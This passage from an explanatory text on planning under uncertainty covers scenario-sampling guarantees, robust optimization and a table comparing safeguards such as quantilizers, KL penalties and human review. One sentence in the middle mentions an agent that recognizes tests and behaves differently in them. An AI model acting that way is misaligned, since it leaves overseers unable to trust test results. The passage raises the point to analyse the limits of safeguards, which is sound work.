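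Campi and colleagues chose eight control inputs, each a whole number from −5 to 5, to bring an uncertain system close to rest. They sampled 1,000 versions of the system. Before solving, the best available bound on how many samples might be needed to determine the solution was 511, too high for a useful guarantee. After solving, they found that three samples were enough to produce the same solution, so the risk was at most 3.9% with 99.9999% confidence. In 100 repeats with new samples, between three and seven were needed, and the actual risk stayed within the bound every time.

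The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many samples will be enough. The 2018 theory covers plans from imperfect algorithms if the algorithm always gives the same answer for the same samples. Garatti and Campi later proved a tighter bound, but it also requires that adding a sample the plan already handles never changes the plan. An exact optimizer with a fixed rule for breaking ties meets this condition. A language model may write a different plan after any change to its prompt, in which case k could be close to N.

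### What convexity does not supply

Convexity does not affect whether a model is right. The mistyped Wyndor model is convex, so a solver can prove that a plan is optimal for that model even though the plan is impossible.

Robust plans and verified networks both depend on the set the modeler chose, and a modeler with doubts can enlarge it. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that a probability distribution is harder to adjust this way, because probabilities add up to one, so giving more weight to one danger takes weight from the others.

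The sampling results assume that the sampled cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases in which the plan will be used. But 953 consecutive quarter-hourly wind readings cover less than ten days of weather, so they are far from independent. Using a plan can also change the distribution, as when a routing plan sends every truck down a road that used to be empty. And if an agent can recognize a test and behave differently in it, passing any number of tests is no evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

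None of these guarantees ensures that the objective is the right one. The town that left parks out of its objective has a convex problem, yet a weaker search that stopped early might have done less harm than an exact solver.

| Safeguard | Does it need convexity? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of optimality | Yes, unless branch and bound can finish | The formulation and the objective are right |
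| Shadow prices | Yes | The model includes every limit |
| Solving again with new data | No, if the solver still finds the optimum | At least one run makes the error matter |
| Robust optimization | Yes for the worst case, but decisions can be whole numbers | The truth lies in the uncertainty set |
| Chance constraint | Usually, to solve it reliably | The distribution is right |
| Scenario approach, N set in advance | Yes | Cases are independent and typical of the future |
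| Scenario approach, judged afterward | No | The same, and few cases determine the plan |
| Testing on fresh cases | No | The same as for N set in advance, and nobody used the cases to choose the plan |
| Network verification | No, but the network must be fairly small | The network is right about the world |
| Trust region | No | The learned function is accurate near its data |
| Ensemble | No | Its members make different errors |
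| Shrinkage | No | The prior is right |
| KL penalty | No | Very large errors are extremely rare under the reference model |
| Quantilizer | No | The reference model is rarely harmful |
| Review by people | No | Reviewers recognize a bad plan before anyone carries it out |

One safeguard can protect against another's failure only if the two depend on different assumptions. Allowing for 10% errors around the mistyped 0.3 and then verifying the result would add no protection, because both steps use the same wrong number. One trial day in Plant 3 would expose the mistake.
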